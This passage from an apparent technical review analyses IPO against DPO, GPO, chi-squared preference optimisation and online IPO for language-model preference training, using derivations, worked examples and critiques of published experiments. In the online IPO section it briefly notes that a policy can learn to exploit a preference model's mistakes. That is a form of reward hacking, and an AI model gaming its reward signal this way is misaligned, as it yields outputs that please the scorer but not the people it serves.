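| 0.02 | 25 | 26.2 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

The average error is 33%. They attribute the shortfall at τ = 0.01 to too few steps, and the overshoot at τ = 0.2 to measurement noise, which is large relative to such a small target. The test is stronger evidence for the overall scaling with 1/τ than for the exact value at any one setting. Even so, the gap of 3.3 at τ = 0.1 is far smaller than the gap in their main DPO run at the same setting.

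### Two responses

Suppose that only y1 and y2 exist, that everyone prefers y1, and that the reference and μ are both uniform. Half of y1's opponents are copies of itself, against which it wins half the time, and the other half are y2, which it always beats. Its win rate is therefore 3/4, and that of y2 is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the optimal gap is 1/(2τ) and

π(y1) = σ(1/(2τ))

| τ | Gap | Probability of y1 under IPO | Under DPO |
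|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 51.2% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 50.1% | 100% |

Now let a fraction p of people prefer y1. The average IPO loss on the pair is

p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))²

where h is the gap in favour of y1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = (p − 1/2)/τ

The win rates lead to the same answer regardless of how often μ produces each response. For DPO, the optimal gap is logit(p)/τ.

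| Share who prefer y1 | IPO gap | DPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10/τ | 0.41/τ |
| 80% | 0.30/τ | 1.39/τ |
| 99% | 0.49/τ | 4.60/τ |
| 100% | 0.50/τ | infinite |

Near an even split, the DPO gap is about four times the IPO gap, because the logit has a slope of 4 at p = 1/2. The ratio rises to 4.6 at p = 0.8 and 9.4 at p = 0.99. The same τ therefore regularises more strongly in IPO than in DPO, even on pairs where DPO's optimum is finite.

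The straight-line formula makes IPO much less sensitive to chance variation in a small sample. In the earlier example, five people compare two responses, and 80% of the population prefers the first. If four of the five choose it, the IPO gap is 0.3/τ, the correct value for the population. If all five choose it, the gap rises to 0.5/τ. At τ = 1, this raises the policy's probability of producing the popular response from 57% to 62%, while under DPO the probability rises from 80% to 100%.

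With a single label, the IPO gap is 0.5/τ four times out of five and −0.5/τ the rest of the time, which averages to 0.3/τ, again the correct value. IPO limits how far any one label can move the policy, and errors in opposite directions can cancel when the network treats similar pairs alike. But it still fits a misleading label as exactly as a representative one, so it does not prevent overfitting in that sense.

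The same formula covers mistaken labels. If a share ε of labels is wrong and the rest agree, p is 1 − ε and the gap becomes (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), as Xu and colleagues also derive. Flipping 5% of the labels should therefore reduce IPO's gap by only a tenth, whereas the same change reduced the gap by almost nine tenths in Xu and colleagues' DPO runs.

When each pair has one label and shares no responses with other pairs, every pair has the same target, however strong the preference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) compares this uniform target with the difference in reward that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to a pair. IPO aims for τh = 1/2, which in DPO's terms corresponds to 62% of people preferring the chosen response. It therefore pushes harder than the true preference warrants on close pairs, where fewer than 62% prefer that response, and less hard than warranted on clearer ones. A pair on which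 99% of people agree has a Bradley-Terry difference of 4.6, more than nine times IPO's target. The low target on clear pairs provides the regularisation, but it also means that the policy learns no more from a pair where one response is obviously wrong than from one where the choice is a matter of taste.

The target also does not depend on whether the reference was already right. Suppose that 80% of people prefer y1 and the reference already produces it 80% of the time. With τ = 1 and the correct preference probability, IPO raises this to 84% and DPO to 94%. Hu and colleagues prove a more general result for losses that depend on the policy only through a gap of this kind and use the same regularisation strength for every prompt. Under their assumptions, if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference was poor, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on prompts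 where the reference was already optimal.

How serious this is depends on what "optimal" means. Hu and colleagues define it as producing each response in proportion to its Bradley-Terry strength, so that a response preferred by 80% of people in a two-way choice appears 80% of the time. IPO's objective is instead a higher win rate at a limited distance from the reference, and by that standard 84% is an improvement.

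### Three responses

With more than two responses, the pairs share members, and their gaps can no longer all reach the target. Suppose the data contain one comparison of each pair among a, b and c, and that a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. IPO's target is a gap of 1/(2τ) for all three pairs. But the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two, so if those both reached the target, the gap between a and c would be 1/τ, twice the target.

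Let d1 be the gap between a and b, and d2 the gap between b and c. The loss is proportional to

(d1 − 1/(2τ))² + (d2 − 1/(2τ))² + (d1 + d2 − 1/(2τ))²

Setting the derivatives with respect to d1 and d2 to zero gives

2d1 + d2 = 1/τ and d1 + 2d2 = 1/τ

so both gaps equal 1/(3τ). The neighbouring pairs fall short of the target by 1/(6τ), and the outer pair, with a gap of 2/(3τ), overshoots it by the same amount.

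The closed form leads to the same result. Against a uniform μ, the win rates of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so neighbours differ by 1/3. The squared loss has recovered the win rates from three labels, none of which states one. With a uniform reference, the probabilities are as follows:

| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

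If c instead beats a in the third comparison, the preferences form a cycle. Every win rate is then 1/2, so every gap is zero and the policy stays at the reference for any τ, as it does under DPO.

### The original bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems of this size. Their policy was a softmax over three numbers, one per response, and the experiments involved no language model, prompts or text. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and each step used nine comparisons sampled with replacement from the dataset. They ran every setting with ten random seeds, and the results varied very little between seeds.

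The first dataset, D1, ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. On it, DPO always converged to a policy that chose only *a*. IPO kept some probability on all three responses when τ was large and approached the DPO result only as τ became small, as the loss predicts. The paper concentrates on D1 and sets aside D2, in which the preferences form a cycle.

The third dataset was meant to show what happens to a response that never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO it depended on τ. They consider this case much more common in real data than a response that always wins, because a small dataset drawn from a huge set of possible texts will contain many responses that appear once and lose.

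The printed dataset cannot produce this result. It contains two comparisons, one in which a beat b and one in which b beat a, and neither includes c. Both losses depend only on the gap between the scores of a and b, so the gradient for c's score is zero. The two labels cancel, and the best policy under either loss keeps a and b at their reference proportions. Training from a uniform policy should leave c's probability at about one third, with small fluctuations caused by the random batches.

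Azar and colleagues print the same two comparisons in the November 2023 preprint and in the published version. One comparison is probably missing from both. If b also beat c, c would have lost its only comparison, and the pair of a and c would be unobserved, as the paper's text says. DPO would then give c zero probability at every τ. IPO would keep a and b equal and set both above c by a gap of 1/(2τ), which gives c a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. This fits the reported pattern, but the published figure for D3 is not evidence of how the methods behave on the dataset printed beside it.

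Azar and colleagues conclude that these minimal experiments are enough to prove IPO better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. D1 supports a narrower claim, that τ controls IPO's solution but not DPO's when the labels are unanimous. D1 has only three labels, with no stated population behind them, so it cannot show which policy people would prefer. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

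Hu and colleagues later adapted the three-response experiment to preferences that are not unanimous. They assigned a, b and c Bradley-Terry strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that two thirds of people prefer a to b and 86% prefer a to c. With τ = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO produced only a. With large values of τ, both returned to the reference. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO moves between these extremes as τ changes if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. IPO moves between them even when the probabilities are 0 or 1, because its payoff is bounded. They note that datasets with one label per pair do not meet DPO's condition.

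When preferences are this mild, switching between the two losses has nearly the same effect as rescaling τ. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, DPO's optimum reproduces the strengths exactly, at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. IPO's optimum at τ = 1 is flatter, at 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27, but at τ = 0.21 it matches the strengths to two decimal places. When the observed preferences are nearly or completely unanimous, no rescaling of τ can make DPO's optimum match IPO's.

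## What the IPO penalty does not control

IPO sets a target for the log-ratio gap h between two responses. The target does not fix the probability of either response, or of any response outside the dataset, so policies that behave very differently can all meet it exactly.

Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of 0.1 each and spreads the other 0.8 over everything else. The dataset holds one pair, in which A beat B, and τ is 0.5, so the target gap is 1. Each policy in this table brings the IPO loss to its minimum:

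| A | B | All other responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.80, spread as in the reference | 0.02 |
| 0.0146 | 0.0054 | 0.98, spread as in the reference | 0.16 |
| 0.0146 | 0.0054 | 0.98, all on one response with a reference probability of one in a million | 13.5 |

In the last two rows, the preferred response has become much rarer than it was before training. In the third row, the policy nearly always produces a text that appears in none of the comparisons. The rarer that text is under the reference, the larger the KL divergence, which has no upper bound. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives counterexamples of this kind for both DPO and IPO, and explains that they arise because both losses enforce the regularisation only on the data distribution.

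If μ is the reference policy, the KL divergence at the optimum of IPO's objective is at most 1/(2τ), which is 1 in this example. But on a finite dataset the loss has many other minimisers, and the bound does not apply to them. Some accounts of IPO overlook these minimisers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), for example, states that IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation because IPO's preferences are bounded, whereas DPO's implicit reward is not. That argument is correct for IPO's objective, but not for the loss on a finite dataset.

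### Responses missing from the data

The three-response counterexample from Azar and colleagues has infinitely many minimisers for the same reason. Because μ never produces the third response, the loss can be minimised with that response at any probability below 1. The objective is narrower. At τ = 1, its optimum gives the third response a probability of 23% if it always loses to the other two and 44% if it always beats them. The right value within this range cannot be determined from the data, but a penalty on the actual KL divergence would rule out a value such as 99%.

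The minimiser that training reaches depends on where training starts and how the parameters are connected. If each response has its own score, the gradient for the third score is zero. Plain gradient descent from the uniform reference then raises the first score by 0.25 and lowers the second by 0.25, and the third response ends at 33%, well inside the range the objective allows. The starting point, rather than the loss, keeps the third response near its reference probability. In a neural network, every update changes the probabilities of many texts at once, so starting at the reference gives much less protection.

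### How both likelihoods can fall

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(yw) and log π(yl) with respect to the network's parameters. A training step on one pair moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, by an amount s that depends on the learning rate and on the current gap. For a small step, the two log-likelihoods change by

Δ log π(yw) = s(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

Δ log π(yl) = s(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

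Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap grows by s‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative while s is positive. The preferred response still becomes less likely if g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the two responses share much of their text, so that lowering the likelihood of one also lowers the likelihood of the other. When the inequality holds, the rejected response has the larger gradient, so its likelihood falls too. If each response has a separate score, the inequality never holds, and a step on a pair always makes the preferred response more likely.

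DPO and IPO differ only in s. At the start of training every gap is zero, so each method weights all pairs equally, and the two methods' first gradients point in the same direction. Evidence about DPO is therefore relevant to IPO, at least early in training. Later, IPO stops pushing a pair's gap up once it reaches the target, while DPO keeps pushing.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses drop sharply under DPO, on test data as well as during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the loss falls steadily while the preferred response becomes less likely. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance if they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Catastrophic displacement occurred even with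 one prompt and single-token responses, where some of the freed probability went to tokens opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

### Likelihood and quality

A falling likelihood is thus not a fault in itself and may even help. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied how likelihood relates to quality under DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R for one pass over the data, with six hyperparameter values per method. The datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a proprietary set of more than 100,000. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo.

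Win probability was highest at intermediate likelihoods of the preferred responses. A quadratic curve fitted this relationship with about 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model, and 26% less for the larger one. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but an improvement this large suggests a real peak. A large likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses did not guarantee quality. In DPO and IPO runs where the gap became excessive, win probability declined after about 1,000 steps.

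Shi and colleagues suggest that a moderate fall in likelihood helps because it makes the model more likely to use other wordings. Models with lower likelihoods wrote more varied text, and their win probability rose early in training. Models with higher likelihoods did better on two sets of factual questions, so the best level probably depends on what the model is for.

They also looked for signs that the fall had gone too far, using the ten most likely tokens at each point in a response. The first sign is a reversal in the entropy of these tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first, as other tokens caught up with those of the preferred responses. It later fell as the policy began to favour the other tokens, often around the time win probability peaked. The second sign is a decline in the ten tokens' total probability,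 which makes the output more random and can lead a model to mix languages. This decline appeared in the hinge-loss runs, where entropy kept rising. A developer could monitor both quantities and stop training when either changes direction.

These results are correlations. Likelihood, gap size, training time and regularisation strength all varied together, so likelihood itself may not have caused the changes in quality. The judge was a reward model, which may have shared biases with the training data.

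A common remedy is to add a supervised loss that rewards a high likelihood of the preferred response, as in the training of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron. Shi and colleagues tried this with DPO at three regularisation strengths. The extra loss had little effect on quality when it barely changed the likelihood, and it could also raise the likelihood too far. The loss constrains the likelihood of one response in each pair, but it doesn't determine which other texts gain or lose probability.

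### Preference losses as convex functions

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), analyse more generally how losses on pairs keep a policy near its reference. They treat preference learning as binary classification, where the gap h is the prediction and a positive gap is correct. Classifiers are usually trained with a convex function that approximates the number of errors, and each such function f gives a preference method that minimises the average of f(τh). DPO, IPO and the hinge-loss method SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) are three cases:

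| Method | f(z), where z = τh | Slope at large z |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | negative, approaching 0 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 beyond z = 1 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | positive beyond z = 1 |

The original SLiC also has a supervised loss, which GPO leaves out. GPO's version of IPO has its target at 1/τ, so its τ is twice that of Azar and colleagues. Other classification losses lead to new methods, such as one based on AdaBoost's exponential loss, e^(−z).

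While the policy is still close to the reference, h is small and a Taylor expansion gives

f(τh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · τh + ½f″(0) · τ²h²

All these functions slope downwards at zero, so the second term rewards a larger gap and expresses the preference. The third term penalises the square of the gap and provides the regularisation. For IPO, the expansion is exact:

(τh − 1)² = 1 − 2τh + τ²h²

For DPO, it is

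log(1 + e^(−τh)) ≈ log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8

This quadratic has its minimum at h = 2/τ. Near the reference, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with a target of 2/τ, which in the notation of Azar and colleagues means IPO with a quarter of DPO's τ. The two methods' optimal gaps at the same τ also differ by a factor of four when people are almost evenly split between two responses. DPO stops behaving like IPO well before the gap reaches 2/τ, where the real DPO loss is still falling. SLiC's loss has no curvature at zero, so its expansion has no penalty term.

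Farther from the reference, the tail of f determines the strength of the regularisation. As the gap grows, DPO keeps pushing it up with less and less force, SLiC stops pushing, and IPO pushes it back down. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment in which one response beats both others. At τ = 1, DPO and other losses whose slope is always negative converged to policies that give only the winning response, while IPO and SLiC stayed closer to the reference. They add that real preferences are almost never unanimous, so losses like DPO's are also reasonably well behaved in practice. The tail still affects the choice of τ, and in their later sweeps IPO performed best at a smaller value than DPO did.

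### The dataset penalty and the KL divergence

The squared penalty in the expansion is an average over pairs from the dataset:

½ · E[h(y, y′)²], with y and y′ from μ

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues show that the two are otherwise closely related. Write u(y) for log[π(y)/πref(y)], so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). The gradient of the KL divergence is

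∇KL(π ‖ πref) = E[u(y) · ∇log π(y)], with y from π

Now take the squared penalty, but draw both responses from the policy and hold these samples fixed while differentiating. Its gradient is

E[(u(y) − u(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))]

The cross-terms vanish because the two responses are independent and ∇log π averages to zero under π. This leaves 2E[u(y) · ∇log π(y)], which is twice the gradient of the KL divergence. (Tang and colleagues omit the factor of two, which does not affect their argument.) Both penalties therefore shrink squared gaps towards zero, but on different responses.

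A response that the policy often produces but is absent from the dataset can add a lot to the KL divergence while adding nothing to the IPO penalty. A response in the dataset that the policy has almost stopped producing adds little to the divergence but still counts fully in the penalty. The three policies in the first table all have a penalty of ½, while their divergences range from 0.02 to 13.5. Comparing fresh responses from the current policy would bring the two measures closer.

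Tang and colleagues constructed an example in which reducing the penalty need not reduce the divergence. Responses are points on a line, and the reference is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The sampling distribution consists of three narrower curves at randomly chosen positions. The policy has the shape of the reference, shifted by a trainable distance c. The divergence and the dataset penalty are both zero at c = 0, but the penalty also has other local minima, some of them far from zero. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle in one of these and leave the policy well away from the reference. The example is artificial, and training normally starts at c = 0, where the penalty and the divergence move together. But it shows that an argument about global optima, such as the one linking DPO to RLHF, need not describe what happens during training.

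A second test used a 700-million-parameter model and a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. Tang and colleagues trained the model with several values of τ and recorded the penalty and the KL divergence during training. With IPO and a large τ, the penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3 as the divergence rose from about 0.3 to 32. Both grew about a hundredfold, so over this range the penalty was a fair guide to relative changes in the divergence. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in the divergence as ten times as drastic, which is true in absolute terms. With a small τ, the penalty grew quickly and its relationship with the divergence became much looser.

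A developer who monitored only the gaps on the pairs in the dataset would greatly underestimate how far the model had moved. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.5 on those pairs, which is a modest change in the odds. A KL divergence of 32 means that the policy's own responses had become, in geometric mean, e³² times as likely as under the reference. The other losses in the GPO family behaved much like IPO, though the divergence varied slightly more under DPO.

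### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Applying the KL penalty to the policy's own responses would remove this mismatch. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the penalty would still be too weak for training on a fixed dataset, because the KL divergence grows much more slowly than the uncertainty about rare responses.

Suppose the compared responses come from the reference policy. A response with a reference probability of 1 in 2,000 then appears about once in 1,000 pairs, and a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence from the reference of log 2,000, or about 7.6. A response with a probability of 1 in 2 million has a thousand times less evidence about it, but always producing it raises the divergence only to about 14.5.

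Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy by the coverage coefficient

C = E[π(y)/πref(y)], with y from π

C is 2,000 for the first policy just described and 2 million for the second. They define the *chi-squared divergence* as (C − 1)/2. They prove that when a reward model fitted to the reference's responses is applied to another policy, the bound on its average error grows with the square root of this divergence. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence therefore tracks how wrong the reward estimates could be.

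Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one part of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio ρ = π(y)/πref(y), χPO uses

φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ

Suppose the penalty is the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences, and rewards lie between 0 and R. The best policy then raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + R/τ over the reference policy. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/τ). IPO's payoff is a win rate, so R is 1. The two limits are therefore 2 and about 2.7 at τ = 1, but 11 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

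An example from the same paper shows what the weaker limit allows. A learner has n comparisons to choose among four responses. The reference produces a safe response half the time, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of ½, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other rare response and the poor response have a reward of 0. The learner knows these values but not which rare response has the reward of 1. When n is large, neither rare response appears in the data about 14% of the time, and the learner may then pick the wrong one.

 

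With n = 10 and τ = 0.1, a wrong pick has these consequences:

| | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| KL penalty | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalties | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

With the KL penalty alone, every response in the data becomes less likely, and nearly all the probability goes to a response that appears in no comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. The learner can choose between only two reward functions, so it assigns a high reward to a response it has no data on.

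A larger τ would reduce the damage, but it would also restrict the policy where the data are informative. In an extended version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that no τ works well for DPO, even with an added supervised loss. With the best τ, the shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Increasing n from a thousand to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

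Much of Huang and colleagues' argument carries over to IPO, though they do not analyse it. The rewards in their example never exceed 1, so the failure does not depend on the unbounded reward that IPO removes. IPO's objective has the same KL term, with a win rate in place of the reward. If a network wrongly extrapolates a high win rate to texts outside the dataset, the KL term permits the same kind of shift. The example does not show how often networks do this, which is an empirical question.

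Unlike the IPO loss, the χPO loss also changes when both likelihoods in a pair fall together. Between the first two rows of the opening table, h stays at 1, but the difference between the two ratios ρ drops from 0.92 to 0.09, which raises the χPO loss. The effect fades once both ratios are close to zero, because then only their logarithms matter.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline:

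| τ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of τ = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or weaker regularisation, where DPO's gaps can grow most. IPO's finite target also limits these gaps, but the experiment did not include IPO, so it cannot separate the benefit of the chi-squared penalty from the benefit of limiting the gaps.

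## How the choice of compared responses changes the result

IPO scores a response by its win rate against responses drawn from the sampling distribution μ, so a response gains probability mainly by beating those that μ produces often. Even when μ produces every response and the comparisons are unlimited, changing how often it produces each one can change the trained policy, and sometimes which response the policy favours.

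### The four-response example

The earlier four-response example comes from Azar and colleagues. Each entry in this table is the probability that a person prefers the row's response to the column's. The last column gives the row's average, which is that response's win rate when μ is uniform.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
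| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the IPO policy weights each response by exp(10 × win rate). It produces y4 78% of the time, y1 12%, y3 6% and y2 4%.

Now suppose that y2 makes up 70% of the compared responses and each of the others makes up 10%. People's preferences are the same, but y1 is now compared much more often with y2, which it nearly always beats. The win rate of y1 rises to 0.793, while that of y4 rises only to 0.725. At τ = 0.1, a model trained with IPO produces y1 65% of the time and y4 33%, although three quarters of people prefer y4 to y1.

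### DPO ranks responses in the same order

As noted earlier, DPO's optimum ranks responses by the same win rates. To see why, write s(y) for τ · log[π(y)/πref(y)], the score that DPO implicitly gives to a response. On a pair with a score difference d and a preference probability p, the derivative of the average DPO loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, the predicted probability minus the true one. At the optimum, these errors must average to zero for each response over its opponents:

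Σ μ(y′) · σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = p(y ≻ μ)

where the sum runs over all opponents y′. Chen and colleagues derive the same condition. The left side is one increasing function of s(y), the same for every response, so a higher win rate always means a higher score. This holds for any μ that covers all the responses, as long as DPO has a finite optimum and the policy can set each probability freely. With a uniform reference, the two methods therefore rank the responses identically and differ only in how far apart they place them:

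| Response | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y4 | 78% | 99.98% | 30% | 50% |
| y1 | 12% | 0.02% | 25% | 21% |
| y3 | 6% | 0.002% | 23% | 16% |
| y2 | 4% | 0.0001% | 22% | 13% |

These figures contradict the finding of Azar and colleagues that DPO picks y1 at τ = 0.1. With a uniform μ, y4's best-fitting score is 0.85 higher than y1's. y4 also has the higher average log-odds of winning, at 0.82 compared with 0.60 for y1. DPO would favour y1 only if y2 made up more than 51% of the compared responses, and IPO would then favour y1 too.

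The paper gives the matrix and the uniform reference for this experiment but does not report how the comparisons were distributed. A small sample could explain the result, because some pairs would occur more often than others by chance. The left side of the condition above would then no longer be the same for every response, and the two methods could disagree. The example is therefore not good evidence that DPO and IPO favour different responses when there are many comparisons.

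### When the best response does not come first

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response more than half the time, as y4 does in the four-response example. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ guarantees that IPO gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability. For any μ that covers all the responses, they construct preferences under which IPO ranks another response first.

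In their construction, μ is uniform over three responses. A beats B and C 58% of the time each, and B beats C 92% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has a higher win rate against μ (0.61 versus 0.56) because of its large margin over C. At τ = 0.1, IPO with a uniform reference policy produces B 61% of the time, A 35% and C 4%.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. B is more likely than A to be preferred over a randomly drawn response, while A is the only response that a majority never rejects in favour of another. IPO's objective measures how likely a response is to be preferred over a random alternative, so its result depends on which alternatives the dataset contains.

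A suitable μ can always put the Condorcet winner first. If nearly all the compared responses are copies of the winner, the winner wins about half its comparisons and every other response wins less than half. In the example, if the other two responses share the remaining samples equally, A overtakes B once A makes up more than 60% of the samples. For preferences without a single winner, Chen and colleagues prove that some μ ranks every response in the *Smith set* above the rest. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it.

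Both constructions require knowing the preferences in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier comparisons, but leave the method to future work. They also argue that sampling good responses more often is realistic, because a well-trained model already tends to do so.

The problem can arise even when the responses have a clear overall order. Suppose the best response beats each of the others by a narrow margin, while every other response almost always beats those below it. If nearly all opponents are copies of the worst response, the best one has a win rate just above one half and the middle ones have win rates close to 1, so the best response ranks second to last. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some preferences with a consistent order, no μ reproduces the whole order.

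Under a stronger condition, *strong transitivity*, no choice of opponents can give a lower-ranked response the higher win rate. The condition requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model always meet this condition.

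### Skewed sampling

Even when μ doesn't change the order of the responses, it still affects their probabilities under IPO. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every μ that covers all the responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. IPO doesn't assume this model, but its optimum still depends on μ when the model is correct.

The IPO gap between two responses is the difference in their win rates divided by τ. This difference is an average over opponents, so if it is larger against strong opponents, sampling them more often widens the gap. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, provided that, for every k, the average difference against the k strongest opponents is at least the average against all opponents.

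When a pair of responses fails the condition, the gap between them can narrow. For example, suppose three responses a, b and c have Bradley-Terry strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, changing μ from uniform to sampling the responses in proportion to their strengths widens the gap between a and b from 1.47 to 1.61, but narrows the gap between b and c from 2.30 to 2.14. The pair b and c fails the condition because they differ least in how often they beat the strongest opponent, a, which usually beats them both.

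Chen and colleagues identify a more realistic case in which the condition holds for all the good responses. In this case, there are a few good responses and many bad ones, and every good response nearly always beats the bad ones. Comparisons with bad responses therefore do little to show which good response is better, so sampling bad responses less often and good ones more often separates the good responses further. For example, with 10 good responses and 990 bad ones whose Bradley-Terry scores are at least 5 points lower, the result applies if the better of any two good responses wins at least 53% of the time.

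The choice of compared responses gives the developer a way to adjust the strength of regularisation without changing τ. Comparing good responses with each other produces larger gaps between them, which makes the policy less varied. Comparing them with poor responses keeps the good ones close together, because their win rates are all near 1.

### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues replace the fixed μ with the policy itself. In their method, *online IPO*, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a separately trained preference model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The training step then reduces the average IPO loss on that pair, treating p as the share of people who prefer the first response. The gradient treats the two responses as fixed data, so it leaves out the effect of policy changes on which responses are generated.

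Since μ is now the current policy, training can only settle at a policy that satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) · exp(p(y ≻ π | x)/τ)

The policy appears on both sides because it is the best reply to itself. Calandriello and colleagues show that this makes it the *Nash equilibrium* of a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. A player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison, minus τ times the KL divergence of their own policy from the reference, plus τ times that of the opponent's policy.

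The link also holds during training. Multiplying the loss by τ and dropping constants leaves

τh² − (2p − 1)h

where h is the log-ratio gap in favour of the first response. Because both responses come from the policy, the first term acts on average as a KL penalty, as the previous section explained, with four times the gradient of τ · KL(π ‖ πref). The average gradient of the second term is minus four times that of the win rate against a frozen copy of the policy. An online IPO step therefore raises the win rate minus the KL penalty, just as in self-play, where the policy trains against its own latest version.

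In the three-response example, online sampling can put the Condorcet winner, A, first. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 60% of the time, B 34% and C 6%, whereas IPO with a uniform μ favoured B. The policy rarely produces C, so B's wins over C have little effect. At τ = 1, the equilibrium is 35% A, 37% B and 28% C. The regularisation keeps the policy so close to the uniform reference that B is still often compared with C, and B remains the most likely response.

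Unlike the original method, online IPO has to generate text throughout training and needs a preference model, whose mistakes the policy can learn to exploit. IPO's protection against overfitting to single labels also matters less, because the preference model supplies a probability between 0 and 1, which makes DPO's target on any one pair finite too. Online IPO and online DPO still optimise towards different policies. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with only two possible responses, the online IPO solution is also a stationary point of online DPO only if people are evenly split between the two responses.

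### Mixing in the reference policy

Calandriello and colleagues also propose *IPO-MD*, which takes its sampling scheme from an earlier algorithm called Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent). Both responses come from a mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_mix(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1−m) · πref(y | x)^m

Setting m = 0 gives online IPO, and with m = 1 all the responses come from the reference. With intermediate values, the compared responses improve along with the policy but stay closer to the reference.

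At the fixed point, the policy is the best reply to the mixture. Raising the fixed-point equation to the power 1 − m and multiplying by πref^m gives

π_mix(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) · exp((1 − m) · p(y ≻ π_mix | x)/τ)

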